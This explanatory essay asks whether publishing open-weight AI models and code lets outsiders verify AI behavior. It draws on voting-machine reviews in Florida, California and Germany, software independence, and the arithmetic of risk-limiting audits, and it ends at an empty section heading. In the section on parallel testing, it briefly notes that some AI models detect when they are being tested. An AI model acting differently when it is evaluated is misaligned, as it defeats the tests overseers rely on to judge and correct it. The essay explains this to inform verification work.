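# Whether Releasing Model Weights and Code Lets Outsiders Verify AI Behavior

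## Weights, code, behavior and what it means to verify them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, determine how a model responds. Developers release them for several reasons, including wider use and less dependence on any one supplier. Supporters often add that releasing weights lets outsiders check what an AI system does instead of taking its developer's word. Whether outsiders can do so depends on what they want to check. An AI system in use has many parts besides the released files, and a fault in any of them can affect the people who depend on it.

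### The parts of a working system

Most of the models discussed here are large language models. The code breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combines them with the weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions. This produces a probability for every possible next token. The code picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The choice usually involves chance, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question.

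A developer produces the weights through training. A program starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model better predicts the text in a very large collection, the training data. Further rounds of training move its responses closer to ones the developer prefers. The main difference from ordinary software is that nobody writes the weights by hand. If a programmer builds an income limit into a conventional program, another programmer can find the line that sets it, but the weights contain no such line.

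The G7's digital ministers have proposed a vocabulary for AI openness that distinguishes training code, which processes the data and trains the model, from deployment code, which runs the finished model. Deployment code is often standard software. The download page for Ergo, a model that Amazon released in December 2026, gives instructions for running it with Transformers and vLLM, two free software packages that also run many other models.

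The operator, meaning whoever puts the model to use, then adds other parts. A system prompt is standing instructions that the operator places before each user's text, such as the rules for deciding a claim. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search engine or a wage database. The model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. An agent is a model that works through a task in many such steps. Most operators also choose settings and hardware, and some install filters that block certain inputs or answers. A deployment is a model in use, together with everything the operator has added or chosen.

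The tools and settings used with a model's weights can change its results considerably. NVIDIA (2026) offers access to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It lists the model's score on MathVision, a test of math problems with pictures, as 94.3 without tools and 97.8 with them, so tools cut the points lost to errors by more than half. Users can also set reasoning effort to low, high or max, and the published scores come from the max setting. An operator who chooses low to save money runs the same weights but may get worse results. NVIDIA leaves guardrails to whoever deploys the model and advises further testing on data from the intended use.

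### What an open-weight release contains

A release is a folder of files. A copy of one of Moonshot's earlier Kimi models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, includes a licence, a 627-line readme, configuration files, a template that puts conversations into the format the model was built for, some short Python programs and a deployment guide. It also includes the weights, split into 64 files. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the code uses 104 billion of them for each token. At four bits each, the full set of weights takes up about 1.4 terabytes.

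Much is missing from the folder. NVIDIA's page for K3 gives "undisclosed" for the amount of training text, the number of training images, the way Moonshot collected and labeled them, and the data it used for testing. The folder also lacks the operator's parts, such as the system prompt a hospital will write next year or a log of the answers its patients get, because the developer does not have them.

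The G7 ministers propose four grades of model release. "Weights available" means the weights and deployment code are free, but the licence restricts their use. "Open weights" means the same files are released under an open source licence, which lets anyone use, inspect, modify and redistribute them. "Open source" adds the training code and the training data, or a detailed description of any data that the developer cannot legally or technically share. "Open source with open data" requires releasing all the training data. In everyday usage, "open-weight" covers all four grades, since anyone can download the weights in each.

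As of late 2026, these models trail the best closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag as the number of days between the date a closed model first reached the same score on a common index and December 3. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Open-weight models are also heavily used. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), they made up eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models.

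### The case for openness as a means of checking

The OECD's *AI openness*, a summary of its 2025 primer for governments, lists transparency and accountability among the benefits of release, since open weights let independent experts evaluate a model's risks, biases and vulnerabilities. To test a closed model, researchers send questions to the company's servers on the company's terms, and the company can watch the tests, refuse them, or change the model partway through. With the weights, researchers can run a private copy that stays the same, test it as much as their computing budget allows, and measure its internal calculations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) also counts more open research and testing among the advantages of such models, though it is mainly about the risks.

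Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes the Olmo models, argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that trust requires open evidence, meaning training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) as well as the final weights. In support, it cites studies by outsiders. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the data can inflate a model's apparent progress. Others, at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins, used Olmo models to study demographic bias in clinical uses and to compare a model's supposed knowledge cutoff with the information it actually relies on. Ai2 calls a fully open model essential to this work. This is clearly true of the test-question study, because researchers could not have found the paraphrased questions without searching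 the training data.

The standard objection to open-weight releases is that they are not fully open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, requires open source AI to include the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the required data information. The label has legal consequences because some laws impose lighter duties on open models. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that the weights give some insight into why a model produced an output and whether to trust it, but that people cannot fully inspect the model without the code and data behind it. Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same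 as open-weight*, compares an open-weight release to a cake without its recipe. Without the training data, a regulator cannot see how biased the data are or what they contain about biological weapons, and a scientist cannot tell whether they included the answers to a benchmark.

Missing training data matter most when a claim about a model rests on test scores. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 65.4 on a set of Amazon's own software tasks, and called such tasks its most objective measure because it had kept their data out of training. An outsider can download Ergo and run it, but would need both the training data and the tasks to confirm that the two were kept separate. The missing data matter less for other purposes. A regulator concerned about biased answers, rather than biased data, can put matched questions to a private copy and compare the responses. Even if a developer released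 every file on the Open Source Initiative's list, outsiders would learn how the model was made and how to run it, but would have no record of what happened when somebody used it.

Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* makes a related point about safety. It presents a framework, drawn up by researchers, companies and civil society groups, in which assessing safety requires looking beyond the model, because the safeguards, the moderation and the setting in which people use the model also affect the risk.

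### Four claims about one benefits office

An invented example helps distinguish the levels. A public benefits office uses an open-weight model to decide 100,000 claims a month. The office lacks the necessary hardware, so a hosting company runs the model. The office writes the system prompt, which contains the eligibility rules, and connects the model to a wage database. For each claim, the deployment returns a decision to pay or refuse, and an amount. The office tells the public that at most 2% of its decisions, or 2,000 a month, are wrong. A decision counts as wrong if it differs from the one the rules require given the applicant's true circumstances.

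A newspaper, a court or an applicant might want to check any of four claims about this arrangement.

| Claim | In the benefits office | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The released model has some property | Changing only the applicant's name in a file does not change the model's decision | The weights, the code that runs them and suitable hardware; the training data as well, if the property concerns training |
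| A service runs that model | The hosting company runs the published weights, unaltered, for this office | The published files for comparison, and evidence from the running service |
| A deployment behaved acceptably over a period | At most 2% of the decisions made in March were wrong | A complete list of March's cases and decisions that the office cannot alter unnoticed, and independent evidence of the right answer in the cases the checker examines |
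| One particular outcome was right | The office was right to refuse a certain applicant on March 12 | That applicant's file, the rules in force on the day, and evidence of the applicant's circumstances |

Publication gives outsiders nearly everything they need to check a property of the released model, except the hardware and the labor. For checking the claim about the hosting company, it gives them only something to compare against. *Open Technical Problems* notes that anyone can modify open weights arbitrarily. A host might, for example, round the numbers more coarsely so that they fit on cheaper machines. A model's name also doesn't establish which weights are running. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral published the weights after three weeks of extra training had raised the model's coding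 and cyber-defence scores, so any test of Large 4 from before that training was done on different weights.

Even if outsiders have found the released model excellent and the hosting company runs exactly those weights, the office may have copied last year's income limit into the system prompt, so that every applicant whose income falls between the old and new limits gets the wrong decision. The wage database may also return zero for people who changed employers, and the model will then approve claims based on false figures. Neither fault would show up in the published files. Conversely, the host may quietly swap in another model that decides claims just as accurately. The office's description of its system would then be false, though its 2% figure could still be true. The weights and the decisions therefore need separate checks.

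The monthly error rate also doesn't show whether a particular decision was right. An office that errs in 1% of cases has kept its promise, but 1,000 people still get a wrong decision that month. A person can check whether an applicant was rightly refused by comparing the applicant's payslips and lease with the text of the rules, without knowing that the office used AI.

Published weights help investigators explain an error once somebody has found it. If the office kept the prompt, the settings and the data returned by the wage database, an investigator can rerun the case on a private copy, correct one input at a time, and see which correction changes the decision. But because the system chooses tokens partly by chance, a rerun shows what it tends to do with such a case and may not reproduce what it did on March 12. The investigator needs a record from that day to establish what it did.

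### The comparison with elections

Voting machines raised a similar problem earlier. They too help determine an outcome people care about, they run software that few outsiders have seen, and critics have long asked vendors to publish the source code. But voters mainly want to know who won, which is a fact about one election, closer to a benefits office's error rate for March than to any property of a program. After a disputed congressional race in Sarasota County, Florida, in 2006, experts had a chance to find out how much they could learn from reading the code. Many specialists came to put more trust in software independence, the property that an undetected change or error in software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. In elections, paper ballots that voters have marked or checked make this possible. It is less clear what could serve the same purpose in a benefits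 office. A ballot is itself the vote, and anyone can recount it, whereas the right decision on a claim depends on facts about a person's income and household that someone must first establish, and sometimes on rules that two careful officials would interpret differently.

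## What reading voting-machine code could and could not settle

In November 2006, voters in Florida's 13th Congressional District chose between Vern Buchanan, a Republican, and Christine Jennings, a Democrat. The state declared Buchanan the winner by 369 votes out of 238,249. In Sarasota County, however, 18,412 of the 142,532 ballots had no recorded vote in the race, which election officials call an undervote. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, put the county's undervote rate at 12.92%, compared with 2.35% in neighboring Manatee County (Barkakati, 2008, *Results of GAO's Testing of Voting Systems Used in Sarasota County*).

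Sarasota had enough blanks to change the result. At Manatee's rate, it would have had about 3,300, some 15,000 fewer than it did. Jennings led the county's recorded vote by 5.5 percentage points. If those 15,000 ballots had split the same way, she would have gained about 830 votes and won the seat.

All voters in the county except absentee voters used the iVotronic, a touchscreen machine made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S). They touched names on a series of screens, saw a summary of their choices and pressed a button. The machine stored the choices on memory chips and gave voters no paper record to check.

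The machine might have dropped votes, or voters might have missed the race, which shared a screen with a much longer list of candidates for governor. Some voters reported that the name they had chosen did not appear in the summary, and others that they had not noticed the race until the summary showed it as blank. In either case, the machine's memory would hold a ballot with no choice in that race, so a recount could only produce the same blanks.

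### The Florida State University review

In December 2006 the Florida Department of State commissioned a review of the iVotronic's firmware, the program stored on a chip inside each machine. In *Software Review and Security Analysis of the ES&S iVotronic*, Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues (2007) addressed one question, whether a flaw in the firmware could have caused or added to the undervote. The team, led from Florida State University, had eight computer scientists, six of whom read the code. They spent hundreds of hours reading by hand, ran automated tools that search programs for errors, and questioned the vendor's developers. Several also tried machines loaded with Sarasota's ballot.

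The reviewers worked mainly from suspicions, and they list thirty of them with the evidence against each. One was that the machine had overwritten earlier voters' ballots. The reviewers spent about twenty hours on the code that could write to the memory chips. They found that only one place in the program could write a ballot, and that it always picked unused space. Reading works well on a question like this because the relevant code is short enough to follow to the end.

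Another suspected cause of the undervote was an @ sign mistakenly placed at the start of a candidate's name, which makes the iVotronic treat that candidate as one nobody can vote for. The firmware had no check for this mistake. To explain the whole undervote, the mistake would have had to be on about 15% of the cartridges that load ballots into the machines, but the source code could not show what was on the cartridges. The outdated income limit in the benefits office's system prompt is the same kind of fault, because the program works as designed but receives wrong data.

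The team concluded unanimously that the firmware, including the faults they had found in it, neither caused nor contributed to the undervote. Much of their confidence came from evidence outside the code. In Charlotte County, about 26% of voters had left the attorney general's race blank, and that race was placed on the screen much like the congressional race in Sarasota. A newspaper had also found more undervotes in precincts where the median age was over 65, and the reviewers could think of no machine fault that would depend on a voter's age. Both facts suggest that voters overlooked the congressional race, although the team cautioned that neither code review nor statistics could confirm it.

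The reviewers assumed that the machines had run the code they read, and wrote that their observations would be irrelevant if this was false. They did not have the touchscreen controller's software or the code libraries that other companies had supplied. They did not try to prove mathematically that the program was free of defects, and pointed out that nobody can check every path through a program of significant size.

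They also found serious security holes. Several were buffer overflows, in which a program copies data into a space too small for it. The excess can overwrite other memory and let an attacker take control. An attacker could have used one to plant a virus that spread between machines on the cartridges and later erased itself. The team found no trace of such an attack and thought it unlikely, partly because anyone able to do it could have switched votes quietly instead of creating thousands of conspicuous blanks. They still could not "absolutely rule out" an attack, because a skillful enough one would leave no evidence.

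The team's most useful suggestion was that the machines log every touch and every screen. The code that drew the screens and interpreted touches was the hardest to judge. With a log, auditors could have looked at what voters did and saw, and relied less on the code to predict what the machine would always display. The team warned that such a log could also reveal how people voted. They expected less from a paper trail in this case. It could have confirmed that nobody altered the votes after the machine recorded them, but many voters who ignored the summary screen would probably have ignored the paper too.

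Wallach and Dill (2007), computer scientists at Rice and Stanford who had followed the case, wrote in *Stones Unturned* that the state's investigations had given "no persuasive explanation" for the undervotes. They asked for more tests of the hardware and software, and for ES&S's internal records of known bugs.

### Matching the code to the machines

Jennings took her challenge to the House of Representatives, where a task force asked the GAO for help. In October, Barkakati (2007) told the task force in *Further Testing Could Provide Increased but Not Absolute Assurance* that the existing evidence was insufficient. State auditors had compared the firmware on only six machines, too few to support a conclusion about all 1,499. Testers had tried too few of the ways to select a candidate, and nobody had examined what a badly calibrated touchscreen would do. GAO staff then ran the missing tests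 over several weeks.

GAO staff began with the link between the code that experts had read and the firmware. Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the form a machine runs. In November 2007, GAO staff watched ES&S rebuild the firmware from the copy of the source code that Florida held in escrow. The result was identical to the certified firmware. Staff then opened 115 machines, removed the firmware chip from each, read it with a separate computer and compared the contents with the certified copy. All 115 matched. Because staff read the chips outside the machines, they did not have to rely on a machine's own output to identify what it was running.

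From this sample Barkakati concluded, with 99% confidence, that no more than 60 of the 1,499 machines had different firmware. The staff had drawn 58 machines from the 818 that the county had set aside since the election, and 57 from the 681 that it had used again. Suppose that some number D of machines were different, and that all of them were in the group of 818, where a machine was slightly less likely to end up in the sample. The chance that the sample missed every one of them is

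P(D) = 760/818 × 759/817 × … × (761 − D)/(819 − D).

The first fraction is the chance of missing one different machine, about 93%. Each additional different machine adds another fraction to the product, making a clean sample less likely. With ten different machines the chance is still 48%, and with thirty it is about 11%. With 60 it is 1.02% and with 61 it is 0.94%, so a clean sample excludes 61 or more different machines at the 99% level, but not 60.

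Sixty altered machines could not explain the undervotes, which GAO staff had found across all machines and precincts. But if each of the 60 had lost seven votes for Jennings, the total of 420 would have exceeded Buchanan's margin and changed the result. Nobody produced evidence that this had happened, but the sample was too small to exclude it.

The ballot test covered 112 ways of voting in the race. Testers chose either candidate or neither, changed their selection on the first screen, paged back, or made corrections from the summary. Earlier testing had covered 13 of these ways. GAO staff cast 112 ballots on a machine set up for early voting and another 112 on nine machines set up for election day, and the machines recorded every choice correctly.

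For the calibration test, staff deliberately misaligned the touchscreens of two machines. They used five patterns, each with a small and a large shift, the largest about an inch. The machines became harder to use, but on all 39 test ballots they recorded the candidate they displayed. Because the testers had instructions to keep touching the screen until it showed the right name, the results are good evidence that the machines kept a displayed choice, but weaker evidence about what happened when a voter touched the screen once and moved on.

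Barkakati reported that the tests had "significantly reduced" the possibility that the machines were to blame, and recommended no more testing of the software. Absolute assurance was impossible because nobody could recreate the conditions of the election. The staff had tested the machines a year later, following scripts, and someone could in principle have altered the software and then restored it. David Dill, who co-wrote *Stones Unturned*, told Facing South that the findings were not "a clean bill of health for the machines" (*Questions linger following GAO report on contested Fla. congressional race*, 2008).

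On this evidence, the ballot layout is the most likely cause. But even knowing the cause for certain would not have shown whom the 15,000 people meant to vote for, or whether they meant to vote in the race at all. The House dismissed the challenge and Buchanan kept the seat. Sarasota had already given up its touchscreens. The county chose machines with a paper trail in June 2007, according to headlines collected on Ohio State University's page about the court case, *Jennings v. Elections Canvassing Committee of Florida/Jennings v. Dent*.

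### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

California got a much clearer answer from reading code that same summer. Its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had ordered a "top-to-bottom" review of voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Matt Bishop and David Wagner, who had both read the Florida code, led the 42 researchers. Some read source code, while others, called red teams, tried to break into the equipment.

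*California voting systems code review now released* (Blaze, 2007) describes the work of the Sequoia code team, which Blaze led. Blaze and seven colleagues had less than two months to review more than 800,000 lines of code, and they worked in a small windowless room in Berkeley with no voting machines. They and the other teams still found deep security weaknesses in all three systems. Most were elementary mistakes, such as cryptographic keys that never changed, inputs that the program did not check properly, and buffer overflows. Vendors had dismissed the red teams' break-ins as unrealistic, but the code showed that the attacks had worked because the built-in defenses did not function properly.

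On August 3, 2007, Bowen tightened the security requirements and conditions of use, according to the California Secretary of State's office. The documents for the three vendors show that she withdrew approval of their systems and restored it with conditions. They also include rules for hand tallies after elections.

### Why finding a fault is easier than ruling one out

The reviewers in both states were highly skilled, and some were the same people, yet California got a firm answer and Florida a guarded one, mainly because they reached different kinds of conclusion. A reader can prove that a program has a fault with one example, which anyone can check by looking at the same lines or trying the attack, but proving that it has no faults requires having missed nothing. Blaze wrote that no review can hope to find every bug, and that a vendor could disguise a backdoor so well that it would be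 almost impossible to detect. Machine-checked proofs can cover every path for some properties of some programs, but even then someone must show that the voting machines ran that program.

Failing to find a fault is evidence that there isn't one, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the reviewers were to find it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a firmware fault caused Sarasota's undervotes, and a 90% chance that reviewers would find such a fault. If they find nothing, the observer should lower the 30% to about 4%. For a disguised backdoor that reviewers would have only a 10% chance of finding, the 30% should fall only to about 28%. The Florida team had good reason to be confident about ordinary bugs, because they were looking for something that had affected thousands of ballots. They had much less reason to be confident that no skilled attacker had tampered with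 the machines and then removed the evidence.

A proven fault in the code also does not show that a result was wrong. California's reviewers found flaws that would let someone tamper with an election, but the flaws did not show whether anyone had. In Florida the team found buffer overflows and still concluded that the firmware had not caused the undervotes. Even a well-written program can miscount if an official loads the wrong ballot file, so somebody has to examine the votes to find out whether the count was right.

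### Whether publishing the code would help

The reviewers in Florida and California read the code with official permission, and the Florida team had to keep three appendices confidential. Other people had less access. In January 2007, a bipartisan group of voters appealed a court ruling that blocked an independent investigation of Sarasota's machines, according to *Press Releases* (2007) from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. If the source code had been published, the voters' own experts could at least have read it.

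Some of the people best placed to argue for publishing voting-machine code came to doubt how much it would achieve. In *Source Availability and E-Voting*, a 2004 article subtitled "An Advocate Recants", Kitcat explained why the developer of GNU.FREE, an early open source voting program, abandoned it after three years. Kitcat thought that publication tended to improve security, but that few programmers wanted to work on voting software, so the wide review that was supposed to find bugs mostly didn't happen. Voters also had no guarantee that machines would run the published version on election day. In 2003, Diebold used uncertified software in 17 California counties, and ES&S did so in 41 Indiana counties. Whoever installs an open source system can also change it. An Australian government took an open source design with a paper trail and removed the paper trail to save the cost of printers.

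The argument returned in 2017, when James Woolsey and Brian Fox proposed in the *New York Times* that open source voting systems would protect elections from manipulation. Eight specialists replied, including Ron Rivest, one of the originators of software independence. Their reply, *Open-Source Software Won't Ensure Election Security* (Bishop, 2017), argues that an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders must find and fix them all and install the repaired version on every machine. Outsiders can overlook a serious flaw even in widely used open code, as they did with Heartbleed, a bug that affected millions of websites and devices in 2014. Reading the code also won't reveal that somebody has posted the system's password on a website. The group wanted officials to ask how to ensure accurate results "when we cannot trust the computers used to run elections", and recommended an independent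 check, such as a manual audit against a trustworthy paper trail.

The same group nevertheless favored open source voting systems. Openness would let people verify vendors' claims about their software, and the group saw good arguments for public ownership of the system. Such a system could cost much less if it ran on ordinary hardware, and local officials could choose among competing firms for technical support or adapt the software to their needs. Developers could also design it to make audits against the paper trail more efficient. These benefits are substantial, and none of them requires published code to show who won an election. The group worried that people would believe published code could show this, and would feel secure when they were not.

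### The German ruling

Germany's highest court also considered the question, in a case brought by two voters over the 2005 federal election. About two million people in five states had voted on computers that were made by the Dutch company Nedap and stored the votes only electronically. The interior ministry refused to release the test reports, citing the company's trade secrets. One of the voters argued that, because the public could not test the machines, publishing the source code and test reports was the only way to judge the integrity of the election. The same voter objected that each machine calculated its own checksum, the number meant to identify its software, so altered software could display the expected number.

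In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the judges agreed that the machines were unconstitutional and held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and "without special expert knowledge". They found that publishing the source code would not contribute much to this, because only specialists could evaluate it and because the software is examined long before anyone votes. Official tests of sample machines could not make up for the missing check either. Even a review as careful as Florida's would not have met this standard, since most citizens would have had to take the experts' word for it.

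*Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), a press release from the Federal Constitutional Court, explains that the machines' use was unconstitutional because neither voters nor polling officials could check that the machines had recorded the votes correctly. The court found no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated them, and it did not order a new election. It also did not ban voting computers altogether. A machine could, for example, print a record for each voter to check and then keep it for a recount, and the court left open whether other technical methods might also do.

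## How election results are checked without trusting the software

In 2006, Ron Rivest and John Wack proposed software independence as a requirement for voting systems. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) explains that, under this requirement, the software may fail as long as any failure that changes the winner leaves evidence people can find.

To apply the definition, Rivest imagines an adversary who has the source code and can secretly replace any software in the voting system. If the adversary can change who wins without fear of detection, the system is software dependent, as Sarasota's paperless touchscreens were. Paper ballots that voters mark by hand and feed through a scanner are software independent. The adversary can make the scanner report any total, but the ballots stay in the box and people can count them. The test also covers accidental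 failures, since a bug that programmers and certifiers missed can do the same damage.

The experiment's finding also applies to the benefits office. Someone might secretly replace its model with one that refuses a few hundred valid claims a month, and nobody else would know unless they compared the decisions with evidence from outside the system.

Rivest distinguishes two forms of software independence. A system is strongly software independent if people can detect a wrong outcome and officials can correct it without rerunning the election, for example by recounting paper ballots. In a weakly software-independent system, people can detect a wrong outcome but cannot recover the right one. Paper is the most common way to get the strong form, but most recent cryptographic designs have it too. These designs give voters coded receipts to check that the system recorded their votes correctly, and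 they let anyone check the published tally.

The definition does not cover every way software can affect an election. A touchscreen that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others may sway voters, but Rivest places this outside the definition because there is no correct outcome until voters have made their choices.

### Why the software does not count as evidence

Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system." He does not count reading the code as a way to detect altered software, because two transposed characters or one missing instruction can make a large program misbehave at unpredictable times, and nobody can find every such error on the budgets available for voting systems. If reading the code did count, even a paperless touchscreen might pass, since an expert could in principle have found the bad line.

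Even if a program is mathematically proven correct, someone must still show that the machine runs that program and, as Rivest and Virza add in *Software Independence Revisited*, nothing else that could interfere with it. Rivest thought it reasonable to ban software-dependent voting systems. If officials certified one anyway, he thought the manufacturer should have to supply a formal proof of correctness, publish the source code, and make it possible to prove that the machine is running that code.

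Critics of the idea had suggested cheaper substitutes, such as parallel testing, in which officials cast test votes on some machines during the election and check the totals. Rivest objected that the tests would have to be very thorough, and repeated at every election, to catch any error that could change the result. Malicious software might also behave well during a test, since an accomplice could signal whether the machine was in a test or a real election, for instance by touching the screen in a prearranged pattern. Tests of AI models can fail in a similar way, because some models detect when they are being tested.

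Another proposal was to confirm that each machine has the certified version installed, as GAO staff did when they read the firmware chips in Sarasota. This can expose a swapped program, but the certified version may itself contain the error.

The third proposal was to have systems from different vendors record the same votes side by side. Rivest doubted that officials could make this work and pointed out that each system would still depend on its own software. If two systems disagreed, officials would know that something was wrong but not which total to believe, and even systems that agreed might have the same fault.

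### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Software independence only makes a check possible. If a state locks up its paper ballots and never looks at them, its voting system still meets the definition, but nobody learns whether the result was right. Rivest and Virza quote a formula from Philip Stark, a statistician, and David Wagner, one of the Florida code reviewers: "evidence = auditability + auditing".

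An audit that is unlikely to detect altered records provides little assurance. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit that compares a single randomly chosen ballot with its scan. If the software has altered 2% of the scans, this audit has a 2% chance of detecting a mismatch. The system still meets the original definition of software independence, because detection is possible.

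*ALPHA* (Stark 2022) defines a risk-limiting audit as a procedure with a known minimum chance of correcting the reported outcome if it is wrong. The outcome means who won, since exact totals are practically impossible to get right. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at most a 5% chance of going uncorrected. That chance applies only when the reported outcome is wrong, but it is often misread as a 5% chance that the final outcome is wrong. If the reported winner really won and the ballots are sound, the audit cannot change the outcome.

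*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes the procedure, which begins with a compliance audit, a check that the ballots are complete and that officials kept them safe. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) lists the steps in this check. Officials compare the number of ballots sent to each polling place with the number that came back cast, spoiled or unused. They check that no polling place returned more ballots than voters signed for, and they examine the seals on the boxes, the custody logs and the video from the storage room. Lindeman and Stark write that the rest of the audit "might be mere theater" if the compliance audit doesn't produce good evidence that nobody added, removed or altered ballots.

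Next, officials draw up a ballot manifest, which lists every box or batch and the number of ballots in it. Lindeman and Stark's example has 71,026 ballots in 350 batches. Officials should count the paper themselves, because a manifest that relied on the voting system's own count would repeat its mistakes, such as scanning one box twice and missing another.

Officials must publish the results before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will examine, or a cheater could alter only the others. The auditors then roll dice in public to get a starting number, called a seed. A published formula turns the seed into a long list of numbers that look random, so any observer with the seed can reproduce it. Each number identifies one ballot. If the first batch holds 230 ballots and the second 312, number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second batch.

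People then find each chosen ballot and read the voter's marks. Appel and Stark insist that they read the paper itself rather than a scanned image, which software may have altered, or a barcode, which voters cannot read. In their experience, it takes about two minutes to find a ballot and write down the votes in two or three contests.

After examining each ballot or group of ballots, the auditors update a statistic that measures how strongly the sample supports the reported winner. They stop when it reaches a threshold set in advance. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

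Merced County, California, audited its November 2011 mayoral race this way, with a risk limit of 10%. The reported winner led by 194 votes. Each of the four people present supplied two digits of the seed. The county's voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots, so a graduate student had used separate software to interpret images of all 7,120. The auditors drew 198 ballots and compared their own readings with the student's. All of them matched, so the auditors stopped. The student's totals gave the same winner as the official count, so the audit confirmed the official outcome too.

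### The arithmetic for two candidates

A simpler kind of audit needs only the reported result and the paper ballots. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) adapts it from a statistical test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, and *RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) presents it as an algorithm.

Suppose a candidate reportedly beat a single opponent with 55% of the vote, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with a statistic T equal to 1 and draw ballots at random, returning each one before the next draw. For every ballot marked for the reported winner, they multiply T by 0.55/0.50, or 1.10. For every ballot marked for the loser, they multiply it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. After w ballots for the winner and l for the loser,

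T = 1.10^w × 0.90^l.

Each factor is the probability of drawing that ballot if the report is accurate, divided by the probability in a tie. T is the same ratio for the whole sample. The auditors confirm the result when T reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. A sample of 100 ballots that splits 55 to 45 gives a T of only about 1.65, but 600 ballots that split 330 to 270 give 20.2.

To see why the threshold limits the risk, consider a tie, the closest result in which the reported winner did not win. Each draw is then equally likely to produce either factor, so the average factor is

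0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1.

T behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game, never betting more than they have. Suppose the gambler will quit on reaching $20. If the chance of getting there were 6%, the gambler would finish with at least 0.06 × $20 = $1.20 on average. That is impossible, because a fair game leaves the average at $1, so the chance is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. If the reported winner actually received less than half the vote, the game is worse than fair. At 45%, for example, the average factor falls to 0.99. A wrong result therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, and otherwise the audit continues to a full hand count. Stark gives the formal version of this argument, using Ville's inequality.

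The limit applies to the chance that T ever reaches 20, so auditors can check T after every ballot without weakening the guarantee. Officials can also stop sampling at any point and count every ballot by hand without raising the risk, as *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) points out.

Logarithms show why the audit takes about 600 ballots. Each ballot for the winner adds 0.0953 to the natural logarithm of T, and each ballot for the loser subtracts 0.1054. If the reported shares are accurate, the average gain is

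0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050 per ballot.

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, and 3.00 divided by 0.0050 is 600. Blom and colleagues' formula, which includes a small allowance for overshooting the threshold, gives an average of 608 ballots. The audit would end after 32 ballots if all of them were for the winner, but an unlucky sample could take much longer.

When the voting system can report how it read each ballot, auditors can compare its readings with the paper, as they did in Merced. This needs a much smaller sample than the simpler audit, where voters' disagreement makes the sample noisy. Auditors making a comparison look only for machine errors, which should be rare. According to Appel and Stark, the number of ballots one comparison method needs at a 5% risk limit is about 7 divided by the margin, provided the auditors find no errors. The margin here is the winner's lead as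 a share of all ballots cast. The table applies both formulas to a two-candidate race with no blank ballots.

| Winner's reported share | Lead | Average ballots, reading paper alone | Ballots, comparing with the machine's readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | about 150 | 35 |
| 55% | 10 points | about 610 | 70 |
| 52% | 4 points | about 3,770 | 175 |
| 51% | 2 points | about 15,000 | 350 |

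Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of ballots auditors must check when they read the paper alone, but only doubles it in a comparison. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives a rule of thumb for the paper-only method: at a 5% risk limit, the number of ballots needed is about 6 divided by the square of the margin. For a race as close as Sarasota's, that is about 2.5 million ballots, ten times as many as voters cast, so in practice the audit would be a full hand count.

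The number of ballots an audit needs to check hardly depends on the size of the electorate. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots, out of 13.7 million, could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California at a 10% risk limit. Across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots. With more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate statistic for the winner against each loser and stop when every statistic passes the threshold. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) gives an example in which three candidates receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote and the expected sample is 123 ballots.

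The method can waste effort when the reported winner did win, but by less than reported. In an example from *ClipAudit*, a candidate reported to have 70% of the vote actually has 60%. On average, ballots from a 60% split fit a tie better than they fit the reported result, so T tends to shrink, and the auditors will probably count all 50,000 ballots to confirm a correct result. Stark's ALPHA method avoids much of this extra counting by re-estimating the winner's share from the ballots already drawn.

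### When voters cannot prove what they saw

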